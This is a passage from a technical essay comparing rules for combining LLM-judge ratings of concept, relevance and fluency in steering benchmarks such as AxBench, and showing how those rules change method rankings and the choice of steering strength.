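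*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) recommends reporting combined scores alongside the separate ones and checking how the ranking changes when the scores are combined differently. In its results, leaving out either of two component benchmarks reversed the order of two models on the positive measures. With little extra work, steering researchers could go further and release the three ratings for every output, which would let readers recompute the ranking under whatever rule suits their purpose.

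## How much a partial failure should cost

Anyone who recomputes a ranking from the separate ratings has to decide how much credit an imperfect output deserves, and that credit varies widely with the scoring rule. Suppose a pretzel recipe reads well and answers the request but mentions the Golden Gate Bridge only awkwardly. It gets 83% of full marks under a plain average, 50% under a product, and nothing under a success rate that accepts only perfect outputs.

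### What each rule deducts

The table applies each rule to five outputs, with AxBench's ratings of 0, 1 and 2 rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1. Lenient success is the joint success rate with a threshold of 1 on every criterion, and strict success uses a threshold of 2. For a single output, each is either 0 or 1.

| Rule | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
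| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lenient success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the arithmetic mean gives the output in the last column a score above zero. It scores a fluent, relevant answer that lacks the concept as highly as an answer with two minor flaws, and higher than one that is passable on everything.

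The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the product rank individual outputs in the same order on this scale. All three give 0 to any output with a zero rating, and otherwise depend only on the number of 1s. If *k* of the three ratings are 1 and the others are 2, the product is (1/2)^*k*, the geometric mean is (1/2)^(*k*/3) and the harmonic mean is 3/(3 + *k*), all of which fall as *k* rises. The minimum and the two success rates give some outputs equal scores but never reverse the order.

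The agreement between the geometric and harmonic means depends on the coarse scale. With ratings from 0 to 100, an output rated 90, 90 and 30 has a geometric mean of 62 and a harmonic mean of 54. An output rated 60 on everything scores 60 under both, so it ranks below the first output under the geometric mean and above it under the harmonic mean.

On AxBench's scale, the three rules can therefore rank two methods differently only because they space the scores differently, and spacing matters only when someone averages over outputs. The spacing differs most when one criterion gets worse and the other two stay perfect. As the concept rating drops from 2 to 1 and then to 0, the harmonic mean deducts 0.25 and then 0.75 from a perfect score of 1, while the product deducts 0.50 each time. Under the product, two recipes that mention the bridge awkwardly therefore have the same total score as one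 perfect recipe and one that doesn't mention the bridge. Under the harmonic mean, the two awkward recipes have a total 50% higher than the other pair.

The spacing also affects how much a flaw on a second or third criterion lowers the score. The harmonic mean deducts 0.25 for the first score of 1, another 0.15 for the second and 0.10 for the third. The product deducts 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125. Because each extra flaw in the same output lowers the score by less, both rules give a higher average to a method whose minor flaws fall in the same outputs. Two outputs with one flaw each average 0.75 under the harmonic mean and 0.50 under the product, while a perfect output and one with two flaws average 0.80 and 0.63.

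### Consistently passable or sometimes perfect

A made-up comparison shows how much the spacing can change the result. Method A always scores 1 on concept and 2 on relevance and fluency. Method B writes a perfect output 60% of the time, and its other outputs are relevant and fluent but leave out the concept. The last column gives the share of perfect outputs B would need to match A.

| Rule | Method A | Method B | Higher score | Break-even share for B |
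|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.83 | 0.87 | B | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.60 | A | 79% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.75 | 0.60 | A | 75% |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | 50% |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | 50% |
| Lenient success | 1 | 0.60 | A | 100% |
| Strict success | 0 | 0.60 | B | 0% |

Under every rule except the arithmetic mean, B's failures score 0, so its average equals its share of perfect outputs. B therefore matches A when that share equals A's score. Under the arithmetic mean, each of B's failures scores 0.67, so B's average is 2/3 plus a third of its share of perfect outputs. This equals A's 0.83 when the share is 50%.

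The arithmetic mean puts B ahead because it barely penalises B for leaving the concept out. The product also puts B ahead, because it halves A's score for mentioning the concept awkwardly. The harmonic mean puts A ahead because it penalises B's failures fully and A's flaw only mildly.

Only a much harsher power mean would change that result. As the exponent falls from 0, A's score drops from 0.79 towards 0.50, its lowest component score. It falls below B's 0.60 only at an exponent of about −6, far below the harmonic mean's −1.

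If A also writes slightly clumsy text, so that its outputs score 1, 2 and 1, the break-even shares become the scores in the 2, 1, 1 column of the first table. B needs 60% under the harmonic mean, which makes the two methods equal. It needs only 25% under the product, but still 50% under the minimum, because the extra flaw doesn't lower A's lowest score.

Either verdict can be right, depending on the use. Someone who can easily see that the concept is missing can retry B until the answer is perfect, which takes 1.67 attempts on average. A company that sends every reply straight to a customer cannot retry, so with B four replies in ten would lack the intended tone. It would probably prefer A, unless customers find A's awkward replies worse than ordinary ones.

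### What a middle rating is worth

How much a partial failure lowers the combined score depends on both the formula and the value given to a 1. The calculations above assume that a 1 is worth half as much as a 2. If a 2 is worth 1 and a 1 is worth *v*, an output with one 1 and two 2s scores *v* under the product and 3/(2 + 1/*v*) under the harmonic mean, and both results are very sensitive to *v*.

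A product with *v* = 0.75 therefore gives an output with one flaw the same 0.75 as AxBench's harmonic mean does with *v* = 0.5. The two rules stay fairly close when there are more flaws:

| Rule | Value of a 1 | One flaw | Two flaws | Three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Two researchers who argue about whether to use the harmonic mean or the product may actually disagree about how bad an awkward mention of the concept is. It is easier to ask people about that than about which formula they prefer.

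The number assigned to the lowest rating also affects the penalty. If the judge used 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, with the same descriptions, the harmonic mean would no longer need a special rule for zeros. An output that lacked the concept but got top ratings for fluency and relevance would have a harmonic mean of 1.8, or 0.40 when rescaled from 1–3 to 0–1. Researchers who apply the harmonic mean to a scale that starts at 1 therefore penalize outright failures much less, perhaps without intending to.

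### How judge errors pass through

The rule also determines how much a wrong rating distorts the combined score. The next table shows the effect of two mistakes. In the first, an output deserves a 2 on all three criteria, but the judge gives it a 1 on one of them. In the second, an output deserves 2, 2 and 1, but the judge gives it 2, 2 and 0.

| Rule | A 2 misread as 1 | A 1 misread as 0 |
|---|---|---|
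| Arithmetic mean | 1 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 1 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 1 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0 |
| Product | 1 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0 |
| Minimum | 1 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0 |
| Lenient success | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Strict success | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The arithmetic mean falls by 0.17 whether the judge misreads a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 0. The harmonic mean falls moderately with the first mistake but drops to zero with the second. This matters for comparisons like the one between A and B, because all of A's outputs score 1 on concept and none of B's do. If the judge reads one in five of A's awkward mentions as no mention, A's harmonic mean falls from 0.75 to 0.60 and its lead disappears.

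Even a judge with no overall bias can distort the harmonic mean. Suppose it wrongly gives 10% of A's outputs a concept rating of 0 and another 10% a rating of 2, so that the average concept rating is still correct. A's average harmonic mean falls from 0.75 to 0.70, because a rating that is too low reduces an output's score by 0.75 and one that is too high raises it by only 0.25. A's average product stays at 0.50, because the two errors cancel out. Under the harmonic mean, unbiased random errors therefore lower the score of a method with many middling outputs, and averaging over more outputs or hundreds of concepts does not correct this.

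A consistently harsh judge causes different problems. Suppose it gives every fluent output a 1 for fluency. Under the minimum, A still scores 0.50 because its concept rating was already 1, but B drops from 0.60 to 0.30 and falls behind A. Under strict success, both methods score 0. The product halves both scores and keeps B ahead, 0.30 to 0.25, while the harmonic mean keeps A ahead, 0.60 to 0.45.

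Something close to this happened in the human study by Xenos and colleagues, where people gave 228 of the 296 outputs a 2 for fluency, but the judge gave at least 107 of those only a 1. That 1 would have reduced an otherwise perfect output's score by a quarter under the harmonic mean and by half under the product or the minimum. This is a practical reason to prefer the harmonic mean's milder penalty when the judge is strict about fluency.

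The harmonic mean is more vulnerable to mistakes in concept ratings. People in the same study gave identical ratings 71.1% of the time for fluency and 67.4% for relevance, but only 54.8% for concept. If people often disagree about whether a concept is missing or merely awkward, there may be no correct answer for a judge to give, yet the choice changes the combined score by 0.75. A finer scale would help. With scores from 0 to 100, lowering the concept score of an otherwise perfect output from 50 to 40 reduces the harmonic mean from 0.75 to 0.67. But judges may not use so many levels consistently.

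### Studies that compared judges with people

Human ratings could show which penalty best matches people's judgement. Most studies of steered text instead test whether a language model rates each criterion as people do. A good combined score requires that agreement, but it provides little evidence about how to combine the ratings.

The AxBench check described by Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the judge and people, using six methods on one model at one layer. If the outputs were divided evenly, each participant rated only about five per method, which is too few to test whether people would rank the methods in the same order. A correlation also ignores any constant difference between raters, so a judge that scored everything half a point lower than people did could have the same correlation with them but produce quite different combined scores.

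Jafari and colleagues ran a similar check on 50 outputs and found an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, which they call moderately strong agreement. They compared GPT-4o-mini with only one person, a postgraduate student who speaks English as a second language, so the check can't show how much people differ from one another. Their version of the statistic also ignores any constant difference between the two raters.

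Xenos and colleagues' study is larger and more careful. Their 23 raters saw the response alone and rated its fluency, then saw the instruction and rated relevance, and finally saw the concept. They could not go back, so learning the concept couldn't change their fluency rating. They did not know which method had produced each response. Each rater also had to pass two test items, including one that repeated a sentence three times, which they had to give a 0 for fluency.

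The rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.548 for both concept and relevance but only 0.194 for fluency. Xenos and colleagues attribute the low fluency figure to different standards and to people giving so many top marks that there was little variation to correlate. This is plausible, but the judge's fluency ratings still barely track people's on individual outputs, so they are a weak basis for any rule that treats a fluency score of 1 as a serious flaw.

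They then applied the harmonic mean to people's ratings. The five methods ranked in the same order as they did with the judge's ratings, and their own method, CCS, scored 1.01 out of 2 both times. The matching order is reassuring, although CCS's first place was easy to reproduce because the runner-up scored at most 0.66. The identical CCS scores are more puzzling, because people were more lenient about fluency, which should have raised the combined score. People were probably stricter than the judge about the concept or relevance of the CCS outputs, and the two differences cancelled out.

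The result does not support the harmonic mean over any other rule. The researchers applied the same formula to both sets of ratings, so they tested only the judge. No rater gave an overall opinion of a response. Most outputs (202 of 296) had only one rater, so there was little room to average out individual mistakes before combining the scores.

### The missing overall verdict

Other human studies of steering also lack an overall verdict. For *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. They steered a Llama-3 model towards six emotions at eight strengths, including zero. Each participant saw the resulting texts for one prompt and rated the intensity of each emotion and how comprehensible the text was, both from 0 to 7.

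As steering strength increased from 0 to 0.35, the average disgust rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86, while the surprise rating hardly changed. Strength also had a large effect on comprehensibility. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15 because it reliably strengthens the target emotion and keeps the text comprehensible, but this reflects their own view of the trade-off. They could easily have asked participants, who had read versions at every strength, which one they would rather receive. The answers would have shown how much clarity participants would give up for a stronger emotion.

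*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) comes closer in form because its raters chose between two completions. The five raters, who were also the paper's authors, each made 200 choices, judging how expressive and how fluent the completions were. Their results broadly matched those of a GPT-4o judge, but showed smaller margins between methods. If this holds more widely, a judge can rank methods correctly and still exaggerate the gaps between them. The raters again judged each quality separately, so their choices don't show which flaws people would accept in exchange for more emotion.

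There seems to be no study that asks people for an overall verdict on steered text and then fits a combining rule to their answers. The closest precedent is from text style transfer. Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, showed annotators 300 pairs of rewritten sentences and asked which of the two was better. They scored each sentence for style, similarity of meaning and perplexity, and used a geometric mean with minimum levels:

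G = ([style − *t*₁]₊ × [similarity − *t*₂]₊ × min([*t*₃ − perplexity]₊, [perplexity − *t*₄]₊))^(1/3),

where [*x*]₊ means *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They adjusted the four levels so that, as far as possible, the sentence people preferred scored at least one point higher than the other. The fitted levels were 63 out of 100 for style, 71 out of 100 for similarity, and 97 and −37 for perplexity.

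With these levels, partial failures lower the score much more. If the style score falls from 100 to 80, a plain geometric mean falls by 7%, while the fitted version falls by 23%. If the style score is below 63, the whole score is zero. The perplexity term is highest at a perplexity of 30 and falls on either side, so very predictable text also loses points. This would have helped penalize the repeated "hair" that Arad and colleagues' ratio could reward.

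However, the fitted levels partly correct for how the measures are scaled. In one of Pang and Gimpel's examples, the original sentence complains about a host who left without a word, and the rewritten version is a broken sentence about food, yet the similarity score is 65. A fitted minimum of 71 turns that score into a zero, which suggests that a middling score on this measure can mean complete failure. An LLM judge's 1 out of 2 may not be comparable to a middling similarity score.

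Pang and Gimpel also assumed a geometric mean and fitted only the levels, so their result can't show that people prefer this mean to a harmonic mean or a minimum. They suggest learning a more flexible function from more annotations and note that different users may want different trade-offs.

*Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models* (Oi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) compares rules for combining scores more directly with people's overall choices. The researchers took 100 examples from each of four tasks, such as captioning a picture or answering a question about it, and annotators chose the best of three responses from different models for each example. A language model that can also read images rated each response on correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness. The researchers then checked how often the response with the highest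 combined score was the one the annotators chose.

| Way of reaching an overall score | Agreement with people's choice |
|---|---|
| Average weighted by the judge's certainty | 73.4% |
| Plain average of the five ratings | 72.6% |
| One overall rating from the judge | 72.0% |
| Almost only the rating the judge was most certain of | 57.7% |

HarmonicEval, a method from Oi and colleagues, takes an arithmetic mean of the scores, with more weight on ratings about which the judge was more certain. Despite its name, it doesn't use a harmonic mean, so the study doesn't support AxBench's rule. HarmonicEval's lead of 0.8 points over a plain average is also too small to matter with 100 examples per task.

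The plain average did well in this test, but the test suited it. Most responses got top marks for fluency, so there were few of the broken outputs that strong steering produces, which a plain average overrates.

The right penalty for a partial failure could also depend on who rates the outputs. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts but between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise doesn't explain the gap, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. A combining rule fitted to experts' choices might therefore fail to match what ordinary users prefer.

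A study of steered text could not separate the harmonic mean from the product on AxBench's scale by asking which of two outputs is better, because both rules rank single outputs in the same order. That question could still test other assumptions, such as whether an awkward concept is as bad as clumsy prose. To measure how far apart people place the outputs, researchers could show them ten answers from a method like A and ten from a method like B, and vary the number of perfect answers in B's set. Health economists use a similar question, the standard gamble, to measure how bad people think an illness is. If people began to prefer B when about 75% of its answers were perfect, their preferences would match the harmonic mean. A switch at about 50% would match the product or the minimum. Repeating the test with two flaws in each of A's answers would separate those two, because the product then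 predicts a switch at 25% and the minimum still predicts 50%.

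## Whether to average before or after combining

Researchers score many outputs for each method, so they can combine the criteria before or after averaging over outputs. Response-level combination applies the combining rule to each output and then averages the results. Average-level combination averages each criterion over all the outputs and then applies the rule to those averages. The two orders can give very different totals from the same ratings.

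Suppose half of a steered model's pretzel recipes are garbled text about the Golden Gate Bridge, scoring 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency. The other half are ordinary recipes that don't mention the bridge, scoring 0, 2 and 2. Every recipe has a score of 0 on one measure, so taking the harmonic mean of each recipe's scores and then averaging gives 0. Averaging each measure across recipes first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2 out of 2. A single recipe with minor flaws in concept and fluency would also score 1.2, although the model never produced one.

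The table compares this model with another that writes perfect recipes half the time and scores zero on everything the other half. Ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Fails on different criteria: response-level | Fails on different criteria: average-level | Fails on everything at once: response-level | Fails on everything at once: average-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
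| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Product | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The order doesn't matter for the arithmetic mean. For the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum, averaging before combining can raise the final score but not lower it. For the product, it can do either.

### Jensen's inequality

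The pattern follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about curved functions. A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is at least as high as the average of its values at those points. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of points. The minimum, the harmonic mean and the geometric mean are all concave, so for each of them

average of the combined scores ≤ combined score of the averages.

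The effect of averaging before or after combining is easiest to check when the combined score is the minimum of the three. Each output's lowest score is at most its concept score, so the average lowest score is at most the average concept score. The same holds for relevance and fluency, so the average lowest score is at most the lowest of the three averages.

For the harmonic mean, let C, R and F be the average scores and M their harmonic mean. Every output, with scores *c*, *r* and *f*, then satisfies

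H ≤ (M²/3) × (*c*/C² + *r*/R² + *f*/F²),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the output's scores, and its weights are the sensitivities of the harmonic mean at the averages. Averaging it over all outputs replaces *c*, *r* and *f* with C, R and F, and it simplifies to M. The average H therefore can't be above M. In the pretzel example, the weights are 0.48, 0.12 and 0.48. The weighted sum is 1.2 for both kinds of recipe, while H is 0 for both.

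If no score is zero, averaging before or after combining gives the same harmonic mean only when the three scores are in the same proportions for every output. For example, a mixture of (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) gets the same score either way. The results therefore differ when outputs are weak in different respects, not simply when some outputs are better than others.

Steering often produces such a mixture, because a strength that is too weak for one prompt can be too strong for another. If a share *q* of outputs is perfect and the rest lack only the concept, the response-level score is 2*q* and the average-level score is 6*q*/(1 + 2*q*). With one perfect output in five, the scores are 0.40 and 0.86. As *q* gets smaller, the average-level score approaches three times the response-level score.

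Published averages put only loose limits on the response-level score. On AxBench's scale, H is at least *c* + *r* + *f* − 4 for every output, so the response-level score lies between C + R + F − 4 (or zero, if that is negative) and M. Averages of 1, 2 and 2 allow a score anywhere from 1 to 1.5. For the prompting averages that Jafari and colleagues measured on Gemma-2-2B (0.74, 1.77 and 1.06), the limits are 0 and 1.05.

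### Why a product can move either way

A product isn't concave, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply. With two criteria *x* and *y*,

average of *xy* = (average of *x*) × (average of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*,

where the covariance is positive if the two scores tend to be high in the same outputs and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Averaging first leaves the covariance out.

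If 60% of a model's answers are true and 60% are informative, the product of the two averages is 36%. The share of answers that are both true and informative could be anywhere from 20%, if every answer passes at least one test, to 60%, if the same answers pass both. For GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the product was about 37%, but 21% of answers were both true and informative, because its true answers were often uninformative.

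In steering, the covariances can have opposite signs. Relevance and fluency tend to fail together, so multiplying their averages understates how often an output has both. Multiplying the averages of concept and fluency can overstate how often an output has both, because those two scores can trade off from one output to the next.

### Dominance in averages

If one method has better averages than another, every average-level rule that rewards higher scores will rank it first, but a response-level rule may not. The first pretzel model averages 1, 2 and 1, so it dominates a model whose every recipe scores 1, 1 and 1. Yet its response-level harmonic mean is 0, while the other model's is 1. The geometric mean, the product and the minimum also rank the dominated model higher, and only the arithmetic mean ranks the first model higher.

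Dominance settles the ranking under every response-level rule if one method's answer to each prompt is at least as good as the other's on every criterion. Comparing averages can't establish this. When Sprejer and colleagues added a prompt to Auto Steer on the 8B model, all three averages improved, but that doesn't guarantee that more responses were good on all three criteria.

The order can also reverse a comparison between two plausible methods. Of the earlier methods, A's only flaw is that it mentions the concept awkwardly in every output, while B is perfect 60% of the time and otherwise leaves the concept out. Combining each output's scores first gives A 1.5 and B 1.2, so A wins. Averaging first gives B 1.2 for concept against A's 1, and both have 2 on the other criteria, so B wins by 1.64 to 1.5. With averaging first, B would win under any of the means or the product, because the two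 methods differ only in their average concept score. That average doesn't distinguish an awkward mention in every output from a good mention in some of them.

The order of averaging and combining can also change how far one method leads another. On MAxBench's original three criteria for Gemma-3-1B, prompting leads DiffMean-r1 by 49% in the published scores, which appear to be combined for each response before averaging, but by only 17% in scores computed from the averages.

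Response-level combination usually suits steering better because users receive individual answers, and a fluent answer to one person doesn't make up for a garbled answer to another. But average-level combination is less sensitive to random judging errors. The unbiased rating errors that lowered A's harmonic mean in the earlier example would leave its average-level score unchanged. Some criteria, such as diversity in MAxBench, apply only to a set of outputs, so researchers can combine them with other scores only after averaging.

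### Practice and the AxBench leaderboard

Most of the papers that state their order combine the scores for each response before averaging. Yang and colleagues say they don't build their overall score from averaged components. *Steering LLMs?* and *Anatomy of Post-Training* also apply the harmonic mean to each output. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on training models to be steerable, does so only for relevance and fluency, so that a reply with a zero on either contributes zero. It reports the concept score separately.

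For each concept, Arad and colleagues average each criterion over five test instructions and take the harmonic mean of the three averages. They then average over concepts. By Jensen's inequality, the resulting score is at least as high as if they had combined the criteria for each response before averaging, and at most as high as if they had averaged each criterion over the whole dataset before combining. Jafari and colleagues' MetaSteer totals match averaging over the whole dataset first.

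Stanford NLP's paper gives the AxBench formula without specifying whether to average before or after combining the scores. Yang and colleagues and *Steering LLMs?* both present the per-response calculation as AxBench's. If they are right, Stanford NLP's leaderboard mixes two scales, because it lists Arad and colleagues' scores for filtered sparse autoencoder features beside its own.

The mixing matters for what filtering appears to achieve. These are the scores on Gemma-2-9B:

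| Source and features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford NLP, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, filtered features | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering seems to multiply performance by 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31 when compared with Stanford NLP's scores, but by 1.9 and 1.2 when compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores. Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher than Stanford NLP's because of different instructions or an unstable judge. Another possible reason is the order of combination, which can only have raised their scores. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is impossible to tell from these totals how much of the difference comes from the order.

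At layer 31, the filtered features lead ReFT-r1 by 0.069 on the leaderboard. This lead is too small to show that they steer better, because Arad and colleagues' score for unfiltered features at the same layer is 0.247 higher than Stanford NLP's, even though the method did not improve. Recomputing every entry from individual ratings, with averaging and combining done in the same order, would remove one source of doubt, but the difference between judges would remain.

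### The rule also chooses the steering strength

AxBench uses the combined score twice for each steering method, first to choose among 14 strengths and then to grade the result. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to choose, so AxBench uses the score only to grade them.

A different rule can therefore change which steered outputs reach the final comparison. In this invented example, steering has two possible strengths and scores run from 0 to 1:

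| Setting | Outputs | Harmonic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak steering | All score 1, 2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Strong steering | 60% perfect, 40% gibberish | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Prompting | 55% perfect, 45% without the concept | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The harmonic mean selects weak steering, which beats prompting 0.75 to 0.55. Rescoring those outputs with the product would put steering behind, 0.50 to 0.55. But using the product from the start would have selected strong steering, which beats prompting 0.60 to 0.55.

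Rescoring saved outputs thus captures only part of the effect of changing the rule. It also puts steering at a disadvantage, because its strength was chosen under the old rule, while prompting had nothing to adjust. Rescoring can therefore produce a false reversal, as it did here, or miss a real one. A fair test needs ratings at every strength, so that the strength can be chosen again under the new rule.

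Averaging each score before combining them can also change which steering strength is selected. If the gibberish in the example scores 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency, the harmonic mean of strong steering's average scores is 0.82, compared with 0.75 for weak steering, so strong steering would now be selected instead of weak.

In practice, the choice of rule can greatly affect which steering strength is selected. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tests HARP, a training-free method built on an AI agent with tools, on ten concepts. Choosing the strength with the best combined score for each concept gives an average combined score of 0.20. Choosing by concept score alone gives an average concept score of 0.78. The paper attributes the gap to strong steering, which expresses niche concepts but damages fluency and relevance. The two figures can come from different strengths, so they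 don't describe a single set of outputs.

Arad and colleagues chose steering strengths by generation success divided by perplexity, but graded the results by the harmonic mean. If choosing by the harmonic mean would have led to different strengths, their method probably lowered their final scores. This would counteract the increase from averaging first, and the published totals don't show the size of each effect.

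### Choosing and grading on the same outputs

Testing a strength on fresh outputs matters because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a method is equally good at all 14 strengths. At each one, a quarter of its outputs score 1.5 and the rest score 0, so its true average is 0.375. With five independent outputs per strength, we would expect the highest of the 14 averages to be about 0.90. If we then scored five new outputs at the chosen strength, we would expect an average of only 0.375. The example is extreme, since real strengths differ in quality, but rules that give many outputs a zero do produce this kind of noise.

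Researchers protect against it to different degrees:

| Study | One strength for each | Separate outputs for choosing and grading |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford NLP | Concept | Yes: five instructions for each purpose |
| *Steering LLMs?* | Pair of feature and label | Yes: repeated cross-validation on 20 instructions |
| *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* | Concept | Yes: five-fold cross-validation on 16 sentence openings |
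| Yang and colleagues | Method | No |
| *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* | Concept | No: reports the highest score |
| *Retrieval is Enough* | Concept | No: reports the highest score |

Cross-validation makes better use of a small set of outputs than a single split. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* divides its 16 openings into five groups, chooses the strength on four and measures it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the fifth. Every opening therefore counts toward the final score, at a strength chosen without it. *Steering LLMs?* repeats a four-way split ten times, so it chooses each strength using 15 responses, where AxBench used five. AxBench chose a strength for each concept, although *Steering LLMs?* describes it as using one strength for all features.

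Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing on the evaluation outputs may inflate their scores somewhat. The bias should be small because they make one choice per method, based on scores averaged over hundreds of concepts for most methods. Taking the highest score separately for each concept creates far more opportunities for chance to raise the result.

Even with separate test outputs, choosing a strength for each concept gives steering tuning that AxBench's prompting baseline lacks. Researchers could tune prompting in a similar way by writing several prompts for each concept and choosing the best on the same five instructions. Or they could use the same strength for every concept, as Jin and colleagues did for FLAS. Jin and colleagues argue that tuning for each concept can hide how sensitive a method is to its strength. Two methods can have the same score after tuning even if one works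 over a wide range of strengths and the other at only one, which would make the second much harder to use on a new concept.

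## Whether the rule changes which method wins

A new rule can reverse the ranking of two methods only if they fail in different ways, for example if one barely mentions the concept and the other follows the instruction poorly. Prompting, fine-tuning and steering do fail differently, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this affects their ranking.

### How each method fails

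For each method, Yang and colleagues report how much the three scores changed from the unsteered model's scores. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts with 20 English instructions each, on AxBench's 0–2 scale. The last column is the concept gain minus the two losses, divided by three. It is exact because a plain average is the same whether the scores are combined before or after averaging, and the unsteered scores cancel out.

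| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Gain in harmonic mean | Gain in plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.947 | 0.253 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.877 | 0.250 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.277 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.798 | 0.249 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.633 | 0.090 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.615 | 0.081 |
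| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.601 | 0.147 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.584 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.449 | 0.053 |
| SSV | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.359 | −0.061 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.321 | −0.062 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.219 | −0.070 |

The fixed prompt is one sentence with the concept's name filled in, while ordinary prompting uses a prompt that a language model wrote for each concept. RePS trains a steering vector on preferences between responses, and SSV trains one on example responses.

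Prompting hardly damages the text, but it expresses the concept less strongly than its closest rivals. A-PSR, LoReFT and LoRA express it more strongly and keep the text fluent, but they lose about three to four times as much relevance as prompting does. The last three methods in the table lose a good deal of both relevance and fluency. For instance, S-PSR's concept score rises almost as much as HyperSteer's, but its harmonic mean rises by little more than half as much.

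The harmonic mean ranks A-PSR first and prompting third, while the plain average ranks prompting first. A-PSR scores 0.355 points higher than prompting on concept but 0.427 points lower on relevance and fluency combined, so it loses about 1.2 points of text quality for each point of concept it gains. That loss puts it behind prompting on the plain average. It can still come out ahead on the harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to low scores, because concept is probably prompting's weakest criterion. Raising concept's weight in the plain average from a third to 38% would be enough to put A-PSR ahead of prompting.

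The lead under the plain average is only 0.024, but it also appears in other languages. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, prompting leads A-PSR by 0.272 to 0.236 on the plain average and trails it by 0.846 to 0.867 on the harmonic mean.

A quality gate can make any of the top four methods win, depending on its limit. Suppose the winner is the method with the largest concept gain among those that lose no more than a set amount of relevance. With a limit of 0.2 points, prompting wins because no other method in the table qualifies. LoRA wins with a limit of 0.4, LoReFT with 0.45 and A-PSR with 0.5. This comparison is a little unfair to A-PSR, which might pass a stricter gate at a lower strength.

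The rest of the ranking is more stable. Six of the 66 pairs of methods in the table change order between the harmonic mean and the plain average, and the methods in each pair are close in rank. The same four methods are at the top under both rules, the same four are in the middle, and the bottom four keep their order. On Gemma-2-9B, only one of the 66 pairs changes order (LoReFT and HyperSteer, whose harmonic means were 0.004 apart), and A-PSR beats prompting under both rules. A-PSR loses much less relevance on this larger model, 0.20 points, while still gaining 1.41 points of concept.

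The plain average also puts SSV, S-PSR and DiffMean below the unsteered model on Gemma-2-2B, while the harmonic mean puts all three above it because of the zero rule. The choice of rule therefore affects whether a weak method seems worth using more than it affects which weak method ranks best.

### One ranking under four rules

Other rules need the actual scores, but the published changes don't include the unsteered model's starting scores. The results in the next table are therefore approximations, based on assumed starting scores of 0.1 for concept and 1.9 for relevance. For fluency, the table includes results for two starting scores: 1.9, which a lenient judge might give, and 1.1, which a strict judge might give. The lower score is plausible because Jafari and colleagues measured an average fluency of only 1.06 for prompted text from the same model. Each result combines the three averages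 and runs from 0 to 1.

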